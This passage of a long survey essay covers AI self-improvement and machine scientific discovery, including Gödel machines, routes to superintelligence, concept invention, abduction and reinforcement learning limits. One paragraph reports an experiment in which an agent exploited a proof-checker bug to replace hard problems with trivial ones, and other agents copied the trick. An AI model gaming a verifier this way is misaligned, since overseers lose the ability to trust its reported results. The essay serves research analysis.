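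This directly answers the demand for a computable objective, but the Nim example shows a weakness. The agent earned three times as much for the observation about pairs of piles as for Bouton's rule, because the observation came first, when most of the easy savings were still available. An agent that went straight to the rule would have earned all 3,896 bits at once. The reward therefore depends on what the agent already knew, as Schmidhuber intends, and is a poor guide to how deep an idea is. New frameworks are also hard to reward, because a new mathematical language lengthens a description as soon as the agent adopts it and may save bits only after the agent has stated many laws in it. No general method finds the shortest description, so an agent can miss a regularity that its search method is bad at finding. The agent also earns as much for a pattern in useless data as for a pattern of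 the same size in useful data.

### Machines that improve themselves

Compression progress changes what the learner pursues, but does not explain how its learning method could improve. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic argument that machines could improve machines, reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

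How far self-improvement would go depends on how much each generation adds, which Eliezer Yudkowsky has framed as a question of returns on "cognitive reinvestment". If every machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as good as the original. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no successor is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original.

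Good's argument assumes a machine that is already better than people at forming new theories, because he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. The argument describes what would happen after someone built such a machine, and gives no reason to think that a weaker system could become one.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, specified a design that could start from a modest program. A Gödel machine contains a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its rewards, its environment and its own initial code. It works as follows:

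1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching and may find a better change later. A successful proof therefore shows that changing the code now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck with a change that blocks a better one, at least as far as it can prove from its axioms. The Gödel machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement.

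Because of this requirement, a Gödel machine could find a reason for a new rule as well as the rule itself. Suppose the machine plays Nim from a table of moves and earns rewards for winning with piles of any size. Before it could replace the table with Bouton's rule, it would have to prove that the rule does better, and Bouton's own argument would be the natural proof.

Ten years later nobody had built one. According to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), finding suitable rewrites would require either a search that takes far too much computation or very powerful axioms, which a programmer would need great foresight to write. The proofs would also have to show that all future rewrites remain beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe another obstacle for modern AI in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A new testing tool may help one programming agent and hinder another, depending on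 how the underlying language model was trained, and there is no practical way to prove which will happen. Their system therefore tests each change on programming tasks.

Most of its successors also rely on tests. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of a version's descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems that can edit the procedure that makes the changes. Testing made self-modification practical, but a test shows only that a change worked on certain tasks, while a proof would have given the reason it worked.

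Checking changes by proof or by testing does not widen a self-improving system's goal. A Gödel machine has to justify every rewrite by its original measure of success. A self-improving Nim program rewarded for quick wins from piles of 3, 4 and 5 could halve the time it takes to look up a move twice. Both changes would be real improvements, but neither would bring it closer to Bouton's theory. Zhang and colleagues assume that better programming makes their system better at modifying itself, which is plausible because the system consists of code. There is much less reason to assume that better programming would also make it better at choosing scientific concepts.

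### DeepMind's two routes beyond human-level AI

In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe four ways AI might go from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, by which they mean AI more capable than large organisations of people. Both proposals are on the list, as coordination among many agents and recursive improvement. The other two routes are larger scale and new kinds of algorithm.

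On the coordination route, agents could divide up a problem as the staff of a research institute do, or trade with one another in a market. A group might then solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and much less from specialising. They leave open how much a group of copies of one language model can benefit from working together.

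They distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement by analogy with human evolution. In the genetic kind, AI systems improve the code, network designs or chips of their successors. In the memetic kind, named after the cultural transmission of ideas, AI systems produce proofs, tools and papers that later systems can reuse. AlphaZero is an example of the memetic kind because it learned from its own games while its design stayed fixed. In the cooperative kind, specialists save effort that the group can use to support more specialists. They point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive.

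The memetic kind is the most relevant to theories, because a theory is a result that saves later work. But Genewein and colleagues also consider it possible that systems trained mainly on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data, a limit they call the abstraction barrier. They suggest that a large group of agents might still outperform people through speed and numbers, although overcoming the barrier may require a new training method. If so, a group could become superhuman at research while using only inherited concepts.

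Their other main worry is that self-improvement will stall or go wrong unless evaluation improves as quickly. The memory that lets a population accumulate discoveries can just as easily spread a way of fooling the verifier. They describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

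A sufficiently broad goal might avoid the problem of a fixed measure. Genewein and colleagues suggest general scientific progress, which would include new theories. But feedback on such a goal is sparse, which makes evaluation slow and progress noisy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related point about models that keep learning after training, in an interview for Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. A chess program can easily check whether a planned sequence of moves is legal, but "the real world is way messier".

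## The case that these systems only search within concepts they are given

A self-improving program can get faster at looking up moves in a Nim table without getting closer to Bouton's theory. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that almost all of today's AI is similarly limited. People supply the concepts for stating solutions and the standard for judging them, and the system searches within those limits. They describe two gaps between this kind of search and open-ended discovery. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and making them stable enough to reuse. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging which new concepts to keep, because much of a concept's value may appear only after long use.

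Cao and Yang illustrate the vocabulary gap by imagining a model that has never encountered mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They write that no current system would form the concept of number by itself, store it and apply it to other things later. They did not run the experiment, so the example explains what they are asking for but is not evidence that a system would fail.

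### A test for a new concept

Any label shortens the description of the thing it names, so a shorter description proves little. Cao and Yang require a concept to repay the cost of defining it across a family of tasks, $F$. Let $L(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a system can find with a fixed amount of searching, and let $L'(f)$ be that length once the system has the new concept, $\pi$. If the search finds no solution, the length counts as infinite. A worthwhile concept meets two conditions:

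- It saves length overall: $L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f)$, where $L(\pi)$ is the length of the concept's definition.
- It extends the system's reach: for some tasks in $F$, $L(f)$ is infinite but $L'(f)$ is finite.

Suppose a system has solved twenty tasks, each with a solution 100 symbols long, for a total of 2,000 symbols. A new concept takes 150 symbols to define and shortens each solution to 60, so the total falls to 150 + 20 × 60 = 1,350. With only three tasks, the concept would raise the total from 300 to 150 + 3 × 60 = 330. It reduces the total only if there are at least four tasks.

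Now suppose the system can only find solutions of up to 100 symbols. A twenty-first task needs 140 symbols without the concept and 90 with it, so the system can solve it only with the concept. The calculation of the saving has to leave this task out, because otherwise the old total would be infinite and the concept would pass however long its definition was.

Bouton's "safe combination" meets both conditions, because one short rule replaces the table of moves and also covers piles too large for any table.

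### When the value of a concept appears late

In the example, the system had access to all twenty tasks when it evaluated the concept. With only three of them, it would have calculated a loss of 30 symbols and discarded the concept.

Cao and Yang distinguish two ways this can happen. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but the evidence is slow or expensive to get, as when a new drug needs years of trials. In the harder case, nobody can yet state the tasks that would justify the concept. Before anyone had the concept of a gene, for example, nobody could set the task of finding the gene behind an inherited disease. A fixed evaluator can't count savings on tasks like that, so Cao and Yang think even a reward for compression progress falls short, since it measures savings on the experience a system already has.

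But an evaluator can keep a concept without estimating its full value. In the example, four tasks are enough to justify keeping it, and the other sixteen can come later. Entropy helped physicists analyse heat engines long before anyone applied it to communication. The verifier gap is therefore most serious for concepts with little immediate use, and people face it too. Cao and Yang write that human science partly overcomes it because many curious researchers pursue ideas with no obvious application. For AI, they suggest a population of agents that keeps apparently useless concepts, similar to the archive of stepping stones.

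### DreamCoder and the ladder of autonomy

Cao and Yang rank systems by how much they control their own concepts and standards. Many of the best-known results in automated discovery come from systems at level L1, such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. In both, a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer selects the best.

| Level | Concepts | Verifier | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
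| L0 | fixed | none that the system runs itself | ordinary chatbots |
| L1 | fixed | fixed, and applied in a loop | FunSearch; AlphaEvolve; theorem provers with a proof checker |
| L2 | the system adds some, for a given kind of task | supplied by people | DreamCoder; AI systems that propose and test research ideas |
| L3 | the system invents them and reuses them across fields | the system revises its own standards | none |

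By these definitions, a self-play Nim program is at L1, however well it plays. But the line between L1 and L2 is less firm than it looks in the table. A theorem prover that works in Lean can write new definitions at any point, so the language does not limit it to a fixed set of concepts. However, it gets no reward for a good definition unless the definition helps finish a proof.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, is the clearest counterexample to the claim that machines never form concepts. It alternates between a wake phase, in which it searches for short programs that solve its tasks, and a sleep phase, in which it looks for fragments that recur in those programs and stores them in a library as new functions. For example, programs that double every number in a list and programs that add one to every number both need instructions for going through the list item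 by item. Once those instructions are a single function, a program that squares every number needs little more than the function's name and an instruction to square. Solutions become shorter, and DreamCoder can find some that were previously too long to find, which is what Cao and Yang's two conditions require.

Cao and Yang concede that DreamCoder does "a bounded version" of concept invention. It works in a formal programming language, on a fixed range of tasks, with an evaluator that people supplied. Those limits are real, but Cao and Yang's formal test also takes the family of tasks as given, so a minor programming function can pass it as easily as a concept like entropy. The two differ in how many tasks they serve and in who thought of those tasks.

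### Whether invention is more than recombination

DreamCoder builds its functions from instructions it already had. Cao and Yang do not consider this enough for open-ended discovery, because such a system can only combine existing units. Yet they also cite the economist Brian Arthur, who described technological innovation as largely the recombination of existing components, principles and practices. If people also mostly recombine what exists, recombination does not distinguish AI from them.

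The formal test makes the distinction even harder to maintain. $L(\pi)$ is the length of the new concept's definition in the old vocabulary, so every concept that could pass is a combination of old ones. Bouton, for example, built the safe combination from binary digits and the difference between odd and even. The test also describes a limit on searching, not on what a system can express. The twenty-first task already had a solution of 140 symbols, which a system with a larger search budget could have found without the concept. That budget may be impossible to provide in practice, because the number of candidates multiplies with every added symbol.

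Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that a system that only recombines within a given type of object could never take the step that led Alan Turing to define his abstract computing machine in 1936, however long it ran. Turing first had to notice that mathematics could describe the routine of a clerk following a rulebook, and nobody had told him what type of object to look for. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, by contrast, are given the type, such as a set or a sequence with certain properties.

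Mathematicians have also reached new concepts by other routes. In the 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to tell apart abstract systems that no earlier method could distinguish. Évariste Galois studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions to find out why some equations of the fifth degree can be solved in terms of roots and others cannot. A list of solved equations would not have told him why, and his approach led to group theory. Gangloff expects that skill at one route will not carry over to the others, which would make a single score for "mathematical creativity" misleading.

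The argument is weakest in its premise that current systems only recombine within a given type, which Gangloff acknowledges is a conjecture based on their results so far. A Turing machine also combines familiar parts (a tape, symbols and a table of instructions), and Turing's achievement was to see that this combination was worth defining. The verifier gap is therefore a better argument for the sceptics than recombination.

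### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, bases his sceptical case on one discovery, general relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that large language models (LLMs) could not have invented it. The title refers to a letter in which Einstein described an intuitive jump from experience to the axioms of a theory, followed by deduction of their consequences. The machine-learning conference ICML later accepted a version as a position paper, *Position: LLMs can't jump*.

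Zahavy identifies the jump with abduction, one of three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example from Nim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | a rule and a case | a result | A player who leaves a safe combination can win, and 1, 4, 5 is safe, so a player who leaves 1, 4, 5 can win. |
| Induction | many cases and their results | a rule | Players who left 1, 4, 5 or 1, 2, 3 or 2, 4, 6 could always win, and all three have even binary columns, so even columns probably win. |
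| Abduction | a rule and a surprising result | a case, or a new rule, that would explain the result | A stranger never loses. Someone who knew Bouton's rule would rarely lose, so perhaps the stranger knows it. |

Zahavy holds that AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but that neither could have produced Einstein's starting point for general relativity. When Einstein began work on the theory in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since they had found Neptune in 1846 from similar irregularities in Uranus's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and would have been more likely to add a planet than to replace the geometry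 of space and time.

Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor rises to meet them all at the same moment, whatever they weigh, just as if they were falling. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small enough region, which is called the equivalence principle. According to Zahavy, Einstein could not have induced this principle, because there was no body of unexplained data to generalise from, or deduced it, because it was one of the premises.

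The claim covers only the premises. Zahavy thinks a language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived the rest. It might even have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but wrongly concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and abandoned them until 1915.

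### The signals Einstein had

Zahavy's historical account is more convincing about prediction errors than about signals in general. Peirce defined abduction as starting from a surprising result, and Einstein had one. In Newton's theory, the mass that resists acceleration and the mass on which gravity acts are separate quantities that need not be equal, yet experiments had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion. Minimising prediction errors would not have led a learner to investigate this agreement, but looking for unexplained regularities might have.

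Physics also contained a contradiction between Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, in which light always travels at the same speed, and Newton's absolute time. Einstein resolved that conflict in 1905 with special relativity, but the new theory conflicted with Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the scientific literature could find the conflict between Maxwell and Newton, much as a program finds a bug in code, but argues that finding an error differs from knowing how to fix it.

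The history of physics supports Zahavy here. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström also removed the conflict between gravity and special relativity, with a theory he published in 1912 and revised in 1913. It was simpler than Einstein's and free of contradiction, so it would have passed a consistency check. But it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and predicted that gravity does not bend light. A machine that generated several such theories and compared them with known data could have rejected Nordström's because of Mercury's orbit. Zahavy's case does not explain where the right candidate would have come from.

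### Bodies and simulated worlds

Zahavy answers that Einstein got his candidate from imagined physical sensation, which a model trained on text does not have. Several replies dispute this. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarise one by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory and treated gravity as the effect of a particle, the graviton. This route does not require imagining a falling observer, but it relies on a theory physicists did not have in 1915, and someone still had to propose the graviton.

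Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts. Planck arrived at the idea by calculation, which is good evidence that a jump does not require a body. But he did rely on data, because he was trying to derive a formula that already fitted the measurements of heat radiation.

Balani and Panda think these systems need a physical penalty that grows with the size of an error and eventually forces them to give up a rule. They show that a language model with fixed weights has no such penalty. But reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to its results, and Balani and Panda give no strong reason why the pressure to revise a rule has to come from energy use.

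Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes a language model that was given a diagram from research on the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer calls this identity abduction, the inference that two separately developed structures are the same thing. Einstein's identification of gravity with acceleration may have been a similar step. Farmer has one documented episode and says it shows only that such inferences are possible without a body. The model also connected two existing structures and did not have to add a new one.

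Even if Zahavy is right about sensation, the argument does not rule out agents that learn in simulated worlds, which Zahavy proposes as the remedy. A video generator can show an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training videos. An interactive world model, such as DeepMind's Genie, lets an agent act and observe the consequences, so a more physically consistent successor might let the agent cut an elevator's cable and see what happens. Silver and Sutton's agents that learn from experience could use such worlds.

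A simulated world can also mislead an agent. A beam of light that crosses an accelerating elevator follows a curved path relative to the elevator. If the designers programmed gravity to act only on objects with mass, a simulated beam would go straight across an elevator standing on a planet. The agent would correctly conclude that gravity and acceleration differ in its world. Einstein assumed that they affect light in the same way, and astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A model trained on ordinary video would do little better, because the bending is too slight to see.

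### Tests of abduction

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. It is disputed whether they can invent an explanation for which no template exists. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, describe this question as still under debate because an AI system called Co-Scientist has generated hypotheses that led to predictions later confirmed in the laboratory.

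Most tests of abduction measure something easier than inventing a concept, and models still get mixed results. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) gave models a formal system and a second version in which some rules might have changed. The models often noticed a change but had trouble working out which rules were responsible, especially when several changes interacted. Zahavy draws a similar distinction between flagging a contradiction and repairing it.

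*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of problems. In one set, the models had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks as evidence arrived over four to six turns. They rarely changed their first answer, which would be a serious fault in a scientist. However, Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this task, or set it to a minimum, so the result may understate what the models can do.

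Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested whether models can abandon the answer that comes most naturally. In their simplest puzzle, one known element leads to a hidden set, which leads to another known element. The simplest hidden set has a single element. The researchers then add rules about an operation on the set:

- It must move at least one element.
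- It must return every element to its place when performed twice.
- It must leave alone the element that the known input leads to.
- The set may contain at most three elements.

The only structure that satisfies all the rules has three elements, one that stays put and two that swap places. On puzzles of this kind, models from three leading companies gave the simplest answer in 106 of 108 trials without the rules, and the correct new structure in 159 of 162 trials with them. So the models can give up a default and introduce elements that the data did not contain. But Shi and colleagues supplied both the form of the answer and the rules that excluded the default, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which principles a theory of gravity should satisfy.

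*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether agents can invent a concept. Its agents explore an artificial world with five areas. They first learn the theory that every visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. This theory is exactly right in the introductory examples but fails in the main world, where several objects can belong to one hidden individual. That individual acts once per time step, through each of its objects in turn, so if three objects share an individual, a meter on any of them shows activity in only one step out of three. At the end of every cycle, the world's 36 objects merge into nine individuals, and most of the objects stop showing activity.

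An agent has 200 actions to find out why, and must then predict three meter readings after an intervention it has not seen. The world has no instruments or words for hidden individuals. Each area also allows a plausible local explanation, such as a limited capacity or a priority list, so an agent can patch the old theory, much as astronomers proposed the planet Vulcan to reconcile Newton's theory with Mercury's orbit.

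When eleven models had to find the concept themselves, they gave up the theory's main axiom in an average of 46.1 per cent of their attempts, but none proposed the hidden individual or restated the problem in new variables. Two stronger systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked in their companies' own programming tools and made discoveries in more of the areas, and one of them restated the problem in new variables. These two systems attempted only four versions of the world, and they differed from the eleven in both model and tools, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Even so, their results make it harder to call the limit structural.

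Another result suggests that the missing concept is only part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues told some agents in advance that hidden individuals existed and described in general terms how they behaved. Those agents made three times as many interventions but established only about one more of the eighteen findings available. If the missing concept had been the main obstacle, supplying it should have helped far more. The agents also struggled to combine evidence from different areas, although a scripted route could collect the necessary readings in 39 actions. No system made the exact prediction within 200 actions. With 600 actions, one system did so once, after Li and colleagues had given it the concept and brought the scattered evidence together.

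## Can a closed loop yield knowledge that was not put into it?

The agents in *ULTRADISCOVERY* could take readings from a world outside themselves, but a program that plays Nim against itself sees only the consequences of rules it already has. A common objection is that such a program cannot gain any information. Two results from information theory make this objection precise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept both results in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, but argue that they ignore how much computation is needed.

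### Two limits on information

The data-processing inequality limits what a system can find out about something it does not observe. Let $W$ be an unknown fact about the world, $X$ the data the system starts with, and $Y$ anything it makes from $X$ without observing the world again. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the number of bits by which $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$ on average. The inequality is

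$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

Suppose a rule book for Nim leaves out whether taking the last counter wins or loses, and a town is equally likely to play either way. Specifying the town's rule takes one bit of information, which the rule book does not contain. A program can play a million games under each rule without getting any evidence of which one the town uses.

The other result concerns length. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. If a program $f$ turns $x$ into $f(x)$, then

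$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. To see why, take the shortest program for $x$, add $f$, and add a few fixed instructions that feed the output of one into the other. The result is a program for $f(x)$, so the shortest program for $f(x)$ can't be longer than that.

Kolmogorov's measure gives an odd result for AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules, without human games. Its trained network takes up megabytes, but by this measure it contains hardly more information than the rules and the training code, which are short. Training uses random numbers, but a computer can generate those from a short starting number, so the whole run is one fixed calculation.

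### Theorems that are already in the axioms

By the same measure, mathematicians learn almost nothing from proofs. Given unlimited time, a short program can print every theorem that follows from a set of axioms by applying the rules of logic in every possible order. The complete list of theorems is therefore no more complex than the axioms and the program together.

A similar short program can solve Nim. It works backwards from the empty position, marking a position safe when no single move from it reaches another safe one. But with three piles of up to a million counters each, there are about 10¹⁸ positions, and a computer that handled a billion a second would need more than 30 years to check them all. Bouton's rule determines whether any given position is safe by adding up 20 columns of binary digits.

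Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and ignores its running time, so by that measure Bouton's rule adds almost nothing to the rules of Nim. But without the rule, a player has no practical way to find out who is winning. A closed loop can discover rules like this because it can do a long computation once and keep a result that saves computation later. The two limits do not rule this out, since they apply even to an observer who can work out every consequence instantly.

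### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers who cannot. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Suppose an observer can only use programs that finish within a time limit $T$. From these it picks the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to record the data $X$ given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which is the amount of structure the observer can find, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random.

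A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity. The best program gives heads a probability of one half on every toss, and recording the tosses still takes 1,000 bits. A string that repeats 01 also has almost none, because a very short program predicts all of it. Data has high epiplexity only if a learner can keep improving its predictions of the data by learning more.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Neural networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The three rules are about equally short, but the networks learned very different amounts from them:

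| Rule | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quickly reached the best possible predictions | low | low |
| 30 | none | low | high |
| 54 | kept improving with more computation | high | medium |

Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network that cannot simulate all the steps can still learn how the patterns behave, and in this sense computation does create information. Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. A learner with limited time cannot work out the strategies directly from the rules, but it can extract them from the results of long training. They advise people who generate training data to use processes without a simple, fast inverse.

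They also tested whether such structure is useful for other tasks. They trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict and has higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had started with the second order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. The experiment supports the link between structure and transfer, but it does not measure how much structure self-play creates, because the games came from Lichess, a website where people play.

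High epiplexity means that a learner has a lot to find, but finding a powerful theory may lower it, so epiplexity doesn't measure how good a theory is. When networks had enough computation to work through rule 54 step by step, they apparently learned the short rule itself, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. Bouton's theorem similarly replaces many facts about positions with one short rule. Finzi and colleagues also warn that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to any given task.

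### Facts that a closed loop cannot reach

The objection is right that a closed loop cannot learn contingent facts (ones that could have been otherwise) about a world it never observes. A closed loop could have derived the consequences of both Nordström's and Einstein's theories of gravity, but only observations could show which was wrong.

Physics therefore needs a verifier that brings in facts from outside the loop, while mathematics does not. An experiment that returns only "pass" or "fail" brings in at most one bit, so twenty results could at best pick out one hypothesis among about a million. A proof checker brings in no outside facts, because its verdict follows from the axioms and the proof. An agent that learns from experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, is not a closed loop as long as its experience comes from the real world.

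### Training a language model on its own output

A language model starts with a huge amount of human text, so the practical question is whether it can improve further by training on its own output. Without a filter, it tends to get worse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model trains on the output of the one before, rare kinds of data disappear over the generations, a process they called model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes their simplest setting, in which each new model trains only on the previous model's output.

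Suppose an expression appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 generated sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case later models cannot learn it. But collapse depends on discarding the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models avoided collapse when developers kept the real data and added each generation's output to it.

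A verifier allows a model to train on only its correct attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, 1,000 attempts will contain about ten correct solutions. Training on those ten makes success more likely, whereas training on all 1,000 would keep the success rate at 1 per cent. But if the verifier checks only correctness, the model can learn to repeat its most common correct method and lose the rare ones.

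In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model usually makes a group of attempts at each problem. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and training favors attempts that score above the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 1/8, so the successful attempt scores 7/8 above it and the others 1/8 below. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

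### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Testing one attempt per problem cannot distinguish the two. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is about 92 per cent. Training that raises $p$ to 50 per cent looks like a huge gain on one try, even though the untrained model could already solve the problem.

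In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their mathematics models were mainly versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few tries at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did increase the range of problems a model could solve.

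Lucky guesses could distort such results. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model got 25 hard problems right, and for 24 of them it reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once.

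Nvidia researchers replied with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) and argued that training for much longer does expand what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which members of the ProRL team co-wrote, tested the ProRL models with between 1,024 and 16,384 tries per question. On one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised success on a single try from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 tries the original model and the trained one both solved everything. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28 per cent on one try against the original's 4 per cent, but with 1,024 tries it scored 30 per cent against 40. ProRL kept its lead on a few puzzles up to the largest number of tries tested, but over all the questions it lost more than it gained.

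Results from 2026 are more divided, partly because researchers have moved beyond mathematics problems with a single answer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. *AuXSpec* (2026) covers models that write formal specifications of what a program should do. The table counts the problems that only one of the two models solved.

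| Study | Task | Tries | Only the starting model | Only the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (ProRL, version 2) | 3,404 questions in many subjects | 1,024–16,384 | 175 | 48 |
| Zhai and colleagues | 100 mathematics problems, no search | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| Zhai and colleagues | 100 questions needing two searches in sequence | 64 | 1 | 5 |
| *AuXSpec* | 300 program specifications | 256 | 1 | 33 |

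The specification result is the strongest evidence for expansion. The gap was still 10.6 percentage points at 256 tries, down from 13.0 at 128. The search result is much weaker, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its trained search agent did better with two tries than the base model did with sixteen, but sixteen tries are too few to find solutions that the base model rarely produces.

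On competition mathematics, the older pattern largely holds. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems. Training raised success on one try from 10 to 19 per cent, but with 256 tries the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write most of each solution and used the trained model's word choices only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. This mixture recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain on one try and solved 67.5 per cent of the problems with 256 tries. The trained model had learned something useful that could not be seen in its own results with 256 tries, perhaps because its solutions had become less varied.

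The training method also matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that changing the training objective let a model solve three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained version solved. In *BroRL* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues from the ProRL team found that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem, but improved again when they raised the number of attempts to 512.

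### How often the model must succeed by chance

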